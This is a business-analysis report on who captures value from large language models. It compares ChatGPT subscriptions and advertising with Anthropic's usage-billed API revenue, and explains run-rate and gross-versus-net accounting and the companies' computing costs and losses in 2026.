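# Who will earn most from large language models: general-purpose chatbots or specialised in-house models?

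## What is being compared, and what does capturing value mean?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. This lets it answer questions, write software and do many other jobs that people describe in words. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sell such programs to the public and to businesses. Other companies build or adapt a model for their own work. Which approach will earn more depends a good deal on what counts as earning.

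Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. A common rule of thumb is four tokens to three English words, and sellers usually quote prices per million tokens. Training is the long computation that sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The company pays for training before the model brings in any revenue. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Every answer costs the company money because it uses chip time and electricity, whereas an extra copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing.

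### How a model reaches a paying user

The most familiar product is the general-purpose chatbot, an assistant for any task, and ChatGPT is the best-known example. People subscribe to it, see advertising in it or use it for free.

Businesses more often want a model that their own software can call. Anthropic sells Claude this way through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and charges by the token. Customers can also buy the same access on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Developers then build Claude into their own products, according to Sacra. In this report, a model sold this way is called a usage-billed model.

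Those products are embedded applications, which are software for a particular job with a language model inside, usually a rented one. Cursor, a code editor, has run on Claude and other models. Programmers pay Cursor, which pays the model's developer.

Finally, a company can have an in-house model, which it trains or adapts for its own products or staff and controls itself. In 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, partly on its own archive of financial documents. Few companies train a model from scratch as Bloomberg did. It is cheaper to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters for others to run and change under a licence. The company may then train the model further on large amounts of text from its field (continued pre-training), or use examples, preferences or rewards to change how it behaves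 (post-training).

These categories differ in who controls the model and how it is paid for, but they often use the same technology. The same Claude model can answer a subscriber in Anthropic's chat application, process documents for a bank that pays by the token, and suggest code inside Cursor. A firm that uses Claude through the API and attaches its own documents to each request does not have an in-house model, however specialised the result looks, because Anthropic still controls the model and its price.

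The usual comparison of chatbots with in-house models leaves out usage-billed models and embedded applications. Customers who pay by usage provided about 80% of the revenue of Anthropic, one of the two leading sellers, in the first half of 2026, according to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026). (An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator, the SEC, before it sells shares to the public.)

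Each sale also draws on a chain of suppliers. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell processors to cloud providers, which rent computing to model developers. Application makers buy tokens from the developers, and users pay the application makers. Some companies fill several of these roles. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade, while Amazon sells Claude to its business customers through its Bedrock platform. Amazon also owned a stake in Anthropic worth roughly $74 billion on paper, according to an April 2026 company filing. Amazon can therefore gain from Claude as a supplier, a reseller and an investor, but its investment gains don't count as revenue from selling AI.

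### Value created and value captured

In an invented example, an insurer pays $2 million a year for an application that saves it $10 million a year in handling claims. The application's maker spends $0.8 million of that $2 million on tokens from a model developer, which spends $0.4 million of what it receives on rented computing.

The technology created $10 million of benefit, and the insurer keeps $8 million, at least for a while. If rival insurers buy the same application, competition may push premiums down until policyholders hold most of the gain. The suppliers' revenues add up to $3.2 million, although the insurer paid only $2 million, because the total counts the same dollars again at each step. After the payments between them, the application maker has $1.2 million left and the developer and cloud provider have $0.4 million each, before salaries and other costs. Value capture is the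 part of the benefit that a company keeps as profit, and none of the three revenue figures measures it.

Suppose the insurer instead drops the application and adapts an open-weight model, at a total cost of $1.5 million a year for staff and computing. Its benefit rises from $8 million to $8.5 million. Yet recorded AI revenue falls, because nobody sells the insurer a model any more and only the part of the $1.5 million spent on rented computing still reaches an AI supplier. The gain appears in the insurer's ordinary profits as lower claims-handling costs, mixed in with the effects of mild weather, higher premiums and everything else that changed the year's result.

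This makes the value of in-house models easy to underestimate or overestimate. They appear to earn next to nothing if only AI revenue is counted, but crediting the insurer's model with the whole $8.5 million ignores the $8 million that the rented product would have delivered. The decision to build was worth the difference, $0.5 million. To measure that difference, an analyst has to estimate what the insurer's costs would have been with the rented product, which outsiders can rarely do.

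Companies that do sell AI publish accounts, which contain several different measures of success. Revenue is what customers pay. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving those customers, which for a model developer is mostly inference. Operating profit is what remains after also subtracting the other costs of running the business, including research, training, salaries and marketing. It is the closest of these to value captured, but it covers only one period and leaves out compute commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity in future years that often bind the buyer whether or not it uses the capacity.

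Anthropic's first half of 2026 shows how far these measures can differ. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives revenue of $16.3 billion, an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion and a net loss of $80 billion. The net loss has almost nothing to do with selling tokens. Most of it came from a non-cash change in the value of convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. The adjusted figure leaves out several costs, including the shares that Anthropic gives its staff. Kedrosky's figure, an operating loss of more than $700 million, is the fairest of the three measures of what the business kept, because paying people in shares gives them part of the company.

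### Why the inventor may not get the profit

Economists studied the gap between inventing something and profiting from it long before language models existed. *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) seeks to explain why innovating firms often earn little while customers, imitators and other companies in the industry benefit. Much depends on how easily rivals can copy the invention. Patents and secrecy sometimes prevent copying, but patents often protect less in practice than in theory. Where copying is easy, the invention soon becomes cheap, and the profit tends to move to whoever controls the complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution, service and a trusted name. These assets give their owner far more power when they are scarce and take years to build than when anybody can rent them.

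The CT scanner is the classic case. The British company EMI developed it and began selling it in the early 1970s. The scanner succeeded, and its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, shared a Nobel Prize. But hospitals also wanted training, maintenance and a supplier they knew, and General Electric already had the sales and service network to provide these. EMI left the business within about eight years of entering the American market.

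Several kinds of company hold likely complementary assets for language models. Cloud providers have data centres and long-standing contracts with business customers. Application makers have products that people already use every day. A bank or an insurer has private records, staff who know the work, and its own customers, so it might profit from a model without selling one. If competing models become interchangeable, Teece's argument implies that profit will shift from model developers towards these companies.

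The weak point in applying the theory is that models may not be easy to copy. Open-weight models suggest that they are, since anyone can download one. But a frontier developer replaces its model every few months, so imitators have to keep catching up, and customers who need the best model available may keep paying for it. This protection lasts only as long as the developer keeps spending on the next model, which makes it a costly substitute for a patent.

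Teece's later article *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* argues that many innovators fail because they do not build, or get access to, the capacities that complement their invention, and it treats obtaining those capacities as a choice between making and buying. Anthropic now faces that choice for both its computing and its applications. It has mostly rented its computing, but Tully reports that in some cases it will buy the chips itself and equip data centres that others operate. It also sells its own applications, such as the programming tool Claude Code, alongside the companies that build similar products on Claude.

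### How $70 billion became $50 billion

Most published comparisons of OpenAI and Anthropic use run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies its usage-based sales over the previous 28 days by 13, then adds its monthly subscription revenue multiplied by 12. For example, hypothetical figures of $4 billion in 28-day usage sales and $1 billion in monthly subscriptions would give a run rate of $52 billion plus $12 billion, or $64 billion. Recognised revenue is what the company may record under accounting rules for services it has already delivered.

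Recognised revenue and run rate can differ widely for a company that is growing fast. Doubling Anthropic's recognised revenue for the first half of 2026 gives about $33 billion a year, while its run rate in July was about $65 billion. In *Annualized Enron Rate*, a hostile account of AI finances, Zitron (2026) objects that annualising suits subscriptions and steady contracts but means little for usage, which customers can cut at any time. He also quotes a market newsletter on another figure that circulated among investors, Anthropic's sales on July 31 multiplied by 365. The objection to annualising usage has force because so much of Anthropic's revenue comes from it. A run rate with a fixed formula still shows the present size of a business that last year's accounts badly understate, but it is poor evidence about next year.

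Anthropic and OpenAI also record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service on a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The accounting professor Francine McKenna explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that a company is the principal, and records the gross amount, if it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. An agent records the net amount. American accounting rules allow two companies with the same business model to reach different conclusions about which they are.

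Suppose the cloud provider keeps $20 of the $100 and inference costs the developer $40.

| How the developer books the sale | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin | Left after inference and the cloud's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, with the cut as a selling expense | $100 | $60 | 60% | $40 |
| Gross, with the cut as a direct cost | $100 | $40 | 40% | $40 |
| Net | $80 | $40 | 50% | $40 |

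The developer ends up with $40 every time, but its revenue and gross margin depend on how it records the cut. Comparing two developers' margins therefore means little without knowing where each records it. Before Anthropic's prospectus became public, Futurum Group expected the SEC to look closely at this classification (*Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the prospectus kept the gross method.

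In September 2026 the difference caused public confusion. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 29 that OpenAI's run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion by OpenAI's own method. The larger number included the partners' share of sales, added back for the reasonable purpose of letting investors compare OpenAI with Anthropic on equal terms. The press was not solely to blame, because the Financial Times, in a passage that Zitron reproduces, wrote that OpenAI had described the $70 billion as a "net" figure when the newspaper asked about it in September.

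The reported growth looks doubtful too. A rise of 70% to almost $70 billion implies a starting point of about $41 billion, close to the figure of more than $40 billion that OpenAI gave in early September. If that starting point was net and the end point gross, much of the apparent growth came from a change of method.

The correction also implies that partners keep a larger share than the $20 cut in the table. If they kept a fifth of each sale, a gap of $20 billion would require $100 billion of partner sales, more than OpenAI's whole grossed-up total. Even if every sale had gone through a partner, the partners' average share would have to be about 29%, so on some sales they must keep much more than a typical reseller's commission. By contrast, a source familiar with the company's finances told Axios that net booking would lower Anthropic's figure by only 6 to 10%.

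The choice between gross and net accounting can reverse the ranking. OpenAI's gross revenue of $70 billion in September exceeds Anthropic's $65 billion in July, but OpenAI's net revenue is $50 billion and Anthropic's is roughly $59 billion to $61 billion. The gross comparison favours OpenAI somewhat because its figure is from a later month and Anthropic was still growing. Net revenue is the better guide to who captures value, because OpenAI's gross figure includes $20 billion that belongs to its partners.

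## How much do chatbots earn, and how much do models billed by usage earn?

Anthropic's run rate was roughly $10 billion a year higher than OpenAI's when both figures excluded the partners' share. Both companies have since given investors their revenue for a full quarter, which depends much less on the choice of formula than run rate does. From July to September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion and OpenAI's was about $10 billion.

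Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic isn't a clean test of chatbots against usage billing. OpenAI grew up around ChatGPT, but its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in November 2026 that business customers bring in most of its revenue, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Anthropic sells most of its output by the token, but it also sells subscriptions. To find out what a chatbot earns, an analyst has to separate chatbot revenue from the rest at both companies, and the two disclose very different information.

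### Filed figures and leaked ones

Anthropic's numbers come from its share prospectus, where American securities law makes a company liable for false statements. The October 26 version covered results to the end of June. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes as unaudited. That figure replaced the $16.8 billion from Bloomberg that Mowshowitz (2026) had used a few days earlier in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq later in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

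OpenAI has published no such document. Its $10 billion figure comes from a call with investors on November 10. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported it, and a Bloomberg report, carried in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), attributed the same number to an unnamed person. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Wall Street Journal saw documents on the results. The evidence for the total is decent, but the evidence for the breakdown is weaker, since it rests on Brockman's remark and on announcements that OpenAI made when it reached milestones.

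### What a ChatGPT subscriber pays

OpenAI's business sales overtook its consumer sales after growth picked up in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), a brief report from the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Nobody has published the exact split, but half of the quarter's revenue, or $5 billion, is a reasonable estimate of consumer sales.

In December 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users. The subscriber count includes business plans, whereas the 50 million reported in February covered only individuals, according to Faisal (2026), *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Counting both groups, paying subscribers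 rose by about 70% in nine months, from about 59 million to just over 100 million. Weekly users grew by a third over the same period, so the share who pay rose from about one in fifteen to one in twelve.

ChatGPT Plus launched in 2023 at $20 a month. Pro, a plan for heavy users, followed in December 2024 at $200, and the Go plan reached the United States in January 2026 at $8.

Advertising supplied perhaps $0.2 billion of the $5 billion in consumer revenue, which leaves about $4.8 billion in subscriptions, or $1.6 billion a month. The number of individual subscribers during the quarter was probably between 50 million, the February figure, and about 90 million, which is December's total minus February's business users. The average individual subscriber would therefore have paid roughly $32 a month if there were 50 million subscribers, $18 if there were 90 million, and $23 at the midpoint of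 70 million.

This average is a rough estimate, and it would change by a couple of dollars if the consumer share were a few points above or below half. The expensive plans still seem to matter, because an average in the low twenties is hard to reach if most people pay $20 or $8. If only 5% of subscribers paid $200, they would account for $10 of the average.

Google's published figures don't allow a useful comparison, because its parent, Alphabet, put Gemini subscriptions in the same line of its 2025 accounts as YouTube subscriptions, storage plans and devices. Google also sells Gemini's better models bundled with storage, so even Google might struggle to work out how much of a customer's monthly payment is for the chatbot.

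### About a dollar a year from each free user

Eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing. Since February 2026 OpenAI has shown them advertisements, first in a test in the United States and by the end of August in more than 40 countries. Free users and Go subscribers see the ads, according to 杨 (2026), in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*. OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and gives advertisers no access to private conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called the idea of advertising "unsettling" and a "last resort", according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

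On August 31, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its advertising had reached a run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. It tells advertisers that people open ChatGPT with a purpose, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. Search engines make their money from the same kind of intent.

Ad revenue of a billion dollars a year is about 2% of OpenAI's September run rate. ChatGPT had just over a billion weekly users at the time, of whom more than 900 million paid nothing, so the ads earned roughly $1.10 a year for each free user, or nine cents a month. The true figure is a little lower because Go subscribers also see the ads. A single subscriber paying $23 a month brings in about as much as 250 free users do.

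But OpenAI's advertising business was only seven months old at the time of the announcement, and the company was still opening its sales tools to buyers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. For ads to match subscriptions, which bring in about $19 billion a year on the estimate above, each of today's 1.1 billion non-paying users would have to bring in around $17 a year, some sixteen times the August level. That isn't absurd, since Meta's accounts for 2024 show advertising revenue of about $161 billion on 3.35 billion daily users, or close to $48 each. But Meta's users come back every day and scroll, while ChatGPT's billion is a weekly count of people who often want one answer and leave.

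What those people want also limits how much they will pay. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, a team of economists that included OpenAI staff, used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages from consumer accounts. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to about 73% a year later. Practical guidance, looking things up and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and computer programming only about 4% of messages. The sample stops in mid-2025 and leaves out business accounts, so it surely understates how much people use ChatGPT for work now. It is still useful for the consumer chatbot, where most use is personal and no employer pays for it.

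### Where Anthropic's usage revenue comes from

Anthropic discloses almost the reverse of what OpenAI does. Its prospectus divides revenue by how customers pay but gives no count of weekly users or even paying subscribers, as noted in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Anthropic earned $13.06 billion from customers who pay by consumption in the first half of 2026, and $3.22 billion from subscriptions. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the consumption customers are businesses, which use Claude for coding, accounting and other tasks. Subscriptions include the Pro and Max plans that individuals buy and the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy. Anthropic does not report these separately, but individuals account for less than a fifth of its revenue, possibly much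 less.

In 2025 the split was $3.80 billion to $0.79 billion, or 83% to 17%, so subscriptions have grown slightly faster than usage at the company best known for billing by usage. The company's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third.

Most of that growth seems to have come from customers Anthropic already had. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September. This measure usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year before, so those customers were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year. If the two figures cover similar periods, existing customers account for roughly three quarters of the increase. Anthropic leaves individual Pro and Max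 subscribers out of the retention figure, on the grounds that a fixed price can't show a customer spending more. The number of customers who had spent more than $100,000 in the previous twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900, and many of those will be existing customers whose spending passed that threshold.

The major commercial difference between a flat subscription and usage billing is that only usage billing brings in more money as customers use more. When a ChatGPT Plus subscriber doubles their use, OpenAI receives the same $20 and pays for more computing, whereas a company that doubles its use of Claude through the API pays Anthropic twice as much.

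Spending per person varies just as widely within Anthropic's business accounts. Enterprise users who did not write code with Claude spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, according to 华尔街见闻, which comes to somewhat under $1,500 a month. A user who doesn't code therefore brings in perhaps three times as much revenue as a ChatGPT subscriber, and a user in that top 5% brings in more than sixty times as much.

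### Why a coding agent uses so many tokens

Chatbot users have to read the answers, which limits how much they can use. At 250 words a minute, someone who read a model's output for eight hours straight would get through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. The list price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, cited in Lauricella's *How Anthropic makes money*. At that output price, the day's reading would cost $4.

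Nobody needs to read most of what an agent produces while it works. Claude Code, for example, takes a goal such as fixing a bug, then plans, writes code, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again, for minutes or hours. One programmer can also run several agents at once.

The larger reason is that a language model keeps no memory between requests. At every step, the agent's software must send the model the whole record so far: the instructions, the files the agent has opened, the commands it has run and their results. The customer pays for the model to read all of it again.

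A small worked example, with made-up sizes, gives an idea of the effect. An agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 50 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, of which the model writes 500 and the test results and files supply the rest. The first request contains 20,000 input tokens and the fiftieth contains 118,000. The average is 69,000, so the total over 50 steps is

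50 × 69,000 = 3,450,000 input tokens.

The customer has sent nearly 3.5 million tokens, although the model has written only 25,000 and the record at the last step is 118,000 tokens long. The total sent grows roughly quadratically with the number of steps, because doubling the steps doubles the number of requests and makes the average record sent with each one longer.

At Opus 5's list prices, the input would cost $17.25 and the output $0.63. But developers store the repeated part of the record and charge much less to read it again. If the repeated text costs a tenth of the normal input price, the whole job costs about $2.90. A chatbot exchange with a 200-token question and a 500-token answer costs 1.4 cents at the same prices. Even with the discount, Anthropic would earn about as much from the agent's job as from 200 such exchanges. A programmer who starts 25 of these jobs every working day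 would spend about $1,500 a month.

Customers accept such bills because the output is worth a lot to them and they can check it. Code, for example, can be tested, and it saves programmers' expensive time. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Rolfes reports that its run rate was above $2.5 billion a year later and calls it the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's growth.

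### The two companies on one basis

The two companies book partner sales differently, so the table shows each company's revenue under both methods. The converted figures are estimates, made by subtracting 6 to 10%, the range Axios reported, from Anthropic's revenue and adding about 40% to OpenAI's, the proportion implied by its corrected September run rate. Neither company has published converted figures, and the 40% may not hold for the whole quarter.

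| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026, as the company counts | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, as the company counts | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth between the two quarters | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Third quarter, both net of partners' shares | about $10 billion | $15.3–15.9 billion (estimate) |
| Third quarter, both gross | about $14 billion (estimate) | $16.96 billion |
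| Who pays, or how | businesses slightly over half | 80% by usage, 20% by subscription (first half) |
| Origin of the quarterly figures | reports of investor briefings | prospectus, unaudited for the third quarter |

Anthropic earned more in the quarter on either basis. By net revenue it was ahead by more than half.

Although the growth rates were equal, the quarters were very different. Anthropic's annualised run rate was already a little over $65 billion in July, a pace that would have brought in about $16.3 billion over the quarter. Actual revenue was only about 4% higher, so most of the jump from $11.6 billion had happened by July, and Anthropic grew slowly after that. It also gave up about $600 million through lower prices on new models and contractual discounts, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown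 to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, mentions claims that usage dips in the summer, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, must have climbed steeply within the quarter. A run rate of $50 billion means about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves $5.8 billion for July and August together. In September, Mills reported growth of more than 70%, which could have come from comparing a net figure with a gross one. The quarterly total suggests that growth of about that size was real, even though the $70 billion reported with it was on a different basis from OpenAI's usual figures. Bloomberg attributed the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger effort to sell agents.

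By the end of September, customers were probably spending about as much on OpenAI's models as on Anthropic's. Anthropic's annualised revenue for August and September was around $69 billion, and OpenAI's gross run rate was nearly $70 billion. After partners take their share, OpenAI is left with $50 billion a year and Anthropic with perhaps $62 billion to $65 billion. By then, OpenAI trailed Anthropic mostly because it kept less of each sale.

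### Subscriptions and usage across both companies

If Anthropic's revenue split the same way in the third quarter as in the first half, the company earned about $13.6 billion from usage and about $3.4 billion from subscriptions. OpenAI earned roughly $5 billion from its consumer business, including a small sum from advertisers. Its other $5 billion came from businesses, some for ChatGPT seats and some for API calls, in proportions the company has not disclosed.

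Usage-billed models thus earned the two companies between $13.6 billion and $18.6 billion in the quarter, depending on how much of OpenAI's business revenue came through the API. Subscriptions and advertising earned between $8.4 billion and $13.4 billion. Counting Anthropic's sales on the net basis lowers the bottom of the usage range to about $12 billion. On that basis, usage billing still earned more unless the API supplied less than about 15% of OpenAI's business revenue, which would be surprising for a company that sells models to developers on this scale.

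How customers pay is only a rough guide to which product they use. A programmer who runs Claude Code on a fixed-price Max plan counts under subscriptions, although the same kind of work drives usage revenue elsewhere. The overlap is growing. In September 2026 Anthropic began to merge its Claude chat application with Cowork, an agent that opens files and operates office software, so that a user can go from a question to a long task in the same conversation. In December OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users around the world an always-on agent called Dots. When agents like these run inside a flat monthly plan, the developer bears the cost of their re-reading unless it limits how much each subscriber can do.

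Rolfes expects subscriptions to disappear as Claude's customers shift to paying for what they use. He also expects Anthropic to move from charging for tokens to charging for completed tasks, partly because bills that depend on what developers do have shocked companies. This is a reasonable forecast for businesses that run agents all day, but so far buyers have moved slightly towards subscriptions. Subscriptions rose from 17% to 20% of Anthropic's revenue between 2025 and the first half of 2026, and ChatGPT added more than 40 million paying users between February and December.

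## What is left after paying for the computing?

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI took in about $10 billion and lost $10.9 billion, on an adjusted measure that excludes some costs. The gap needs explaining because by the end of that quarter customers were paying for the two companies' models at about the same rate. Anthropic's prospectus gives enough detail to trace most of its money from customers' payments to the loss. OpenAI's spending is harder to trace.

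### Where a dollar of Anthropic's revenue went

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion. Palazzolo gives its margin as 85% in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the gross margin for the half-year, serving customers cost about $2.4 billion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total spending on computing and infrastructure over the same six months as $8.945 billion. Subtracting the $2.4 billion leaves about $6.5 billion for other computing, which must be mostly training and experiments. The operating loss was $693 million, a little below Kedrosky's rounded figure. Total costs were therefore $16.98 billion, of which about $8.0 billion went on things other than computing.

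| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars (rounded) | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 100 |
| Serving customers (estimate) | −2.4 | −15 |
| Gross profit | 13.8 | 85 |
| Other computing, mostly research (estimate) | −6.5 | −40 |
| Left after all computing | 7.3 | 45 |
| Everything else | −8.0 | −49 |
| Operating loss | −0.7 | −4 |

"Everything else" includes about $2.3 billion of stock pay and charitable gifts that cost no cash. It probably also includes the cloud providers' cut, which would be between $1.0 billion and $1.6 billion at 6 to 10% of revenue. That leaves somewhat over $4 billion for salaries, marketing, legal costs and the rest. If Anthropic had counted the cloud providers' cut as a direct cost of each sale, its gross margin would have been between 75% and 79%, which is still high.

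The line between serving and research is harder to draw. The same chip can serve customers in the afternoon and train a model at night, and the company decides how to divide its cost. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026) used data on Anthropic's computing to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. Subtracting all of the first half's computing costs, including research, from revenue gives a margin of 45%. PitchBook may therefore have included in serving costs much of the computing that Anthropic classes as research.

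Classifying costs differently can change a company's gross margin considerably, but it doesn't change the total cost. Anthropic spent roughly $1.60 on computing for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and 55 cents in the first half of 2026, so reclassification cannot fully explain the rise in its gross margin from a reported 40% in 2025.

### The two-dollar claim

Tully reported in Fortune that Anthropic brings in more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. That figure covers only the second quarter, when Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Over the half-year, it brought in $1.82 per dollar. Anthropic calls this ratio "compute efficiency" and defines it as revenue divided by all computing and infrastructure costs, including training. Sacra points out that it is not a gross margin.

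| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.67 billion | −13% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$0.97 billion | 19% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.57 billion | 15% |

The second quarter was therefore the best of the three, and it was Anthropic's only profitable quarter of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). In the third quarter, computing costs rose by about 78% while revenue rose by 47%.

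Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The short-notice computing was priced well above Anthropic's multi-year contracts.

Anthropic has not disclosed how much extra it paid for the short-term capacity. If the short-term price was only 13% above the long-term one, buying the same capacity on long contracts would have saved about $570 million, enough to eliminate the operating loss. Anthropic expects to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open, but it has to commit the money years before it knows what its customers will want.

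### Adjusted profits and an $80.7 billion loss

The adjusted margins in the table leave out stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In the third quarter these exclusions came to about $3.1 billion, which turned an operating loss of $567 million into an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion.

Excluding the one-off charitable match is more reasonable than excluding stock pay. The match has little to do with the cost of selling tokens, while stock pay, at roughly $1.1 billion, will recur every quarter. With only the match excluded, Anthropic's operating profit for the quarter would have been about $1.4 billion.

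In late September, after the press had seen a draft of the prospectus, the technology writer John Gruber dismissed the idea that Anthropic was profitable. In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, Gruber (2026) wrote that the company fed the press stories of profit based on accounting methods it would not define, and that it would never make such claims in writing. He was wrong on the last point, because the published prospectus gives the adjusted margins and lists what they exclude. He has a better case under ordinary accounting, by which Anthropic lost $1.26 billion from operations in the first nine months of 2026.

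About $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. If an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into shares at a fixed price, and the shares then become five times as valuable, the note is worth about $5 billion and the company must record a $4 billion loss. The company has paid out nothing, and it will settle the note in shares. The investor records a corresponding gain. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion, mostly on its Anthropic stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

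So the net loss grew because Anthropic became more valuable. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, since the new shares dilute their holdings. Mowshowitz disregards the loss, arguing that investors have in effect already converted the notes and that the company is profitable.

Mowshowitz relies mostly on cash figures. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more than they paid out in the first half, and Tully puts its capital spending at just $482 million. Mowshowitz also says Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, so it has used up only about $10 billion to build a business with $17 billion of quarterly revenue. By comparison, OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 alone was reportedly $20.9 billion.

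Cash flow makes a company's finances look better than they are if it pays staff partly in shares and rents its data centres, though, because the shares use no cash and the suppliers pay for the buildings and chips up front. With the stock pay included, the company has an operating loss but is close to breaking even.

### Why OpenAI loses so much more

Zitron's reporting, which the Financial Times verified, made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public. According to a summary by Cape Fear Advisors, the company spent $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. Close to half of all its costs went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier and one of its investors, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

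OpenAI's losses in 2026 are smaller relative to revenue but larger in dollars. Dina gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter, or 150% of revenue, and $10.9 billion in the third, or 109%. Companies usually leave stock pay out of such figures, so the loss under ordinary accounting rules is probably larger. The way OpenAI books partner sales makes little difference here, because adding the partners' share back to revenue would bring the third-quarter margin to about minus 78% but leave the loss unchanged.

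Free users are the popular explanation. About a billion people used ChatGPT each week without paying, and OpenAI earned only about $1.10 a year in advertising from each of them. If each free user sends 25 messages a week, together they send about 325 billion a quarter. A short exchange with Claude Opus 5 costs a customer 1.4 cents at list prices, and at an 85% margin the developer would spend about 0.2 cents on it. At that rate, free users would cost about $0.7 billion a quarter. At half a cent a message, to allow for web searches, images and longer reasoning, they would cost $1.6 billion.

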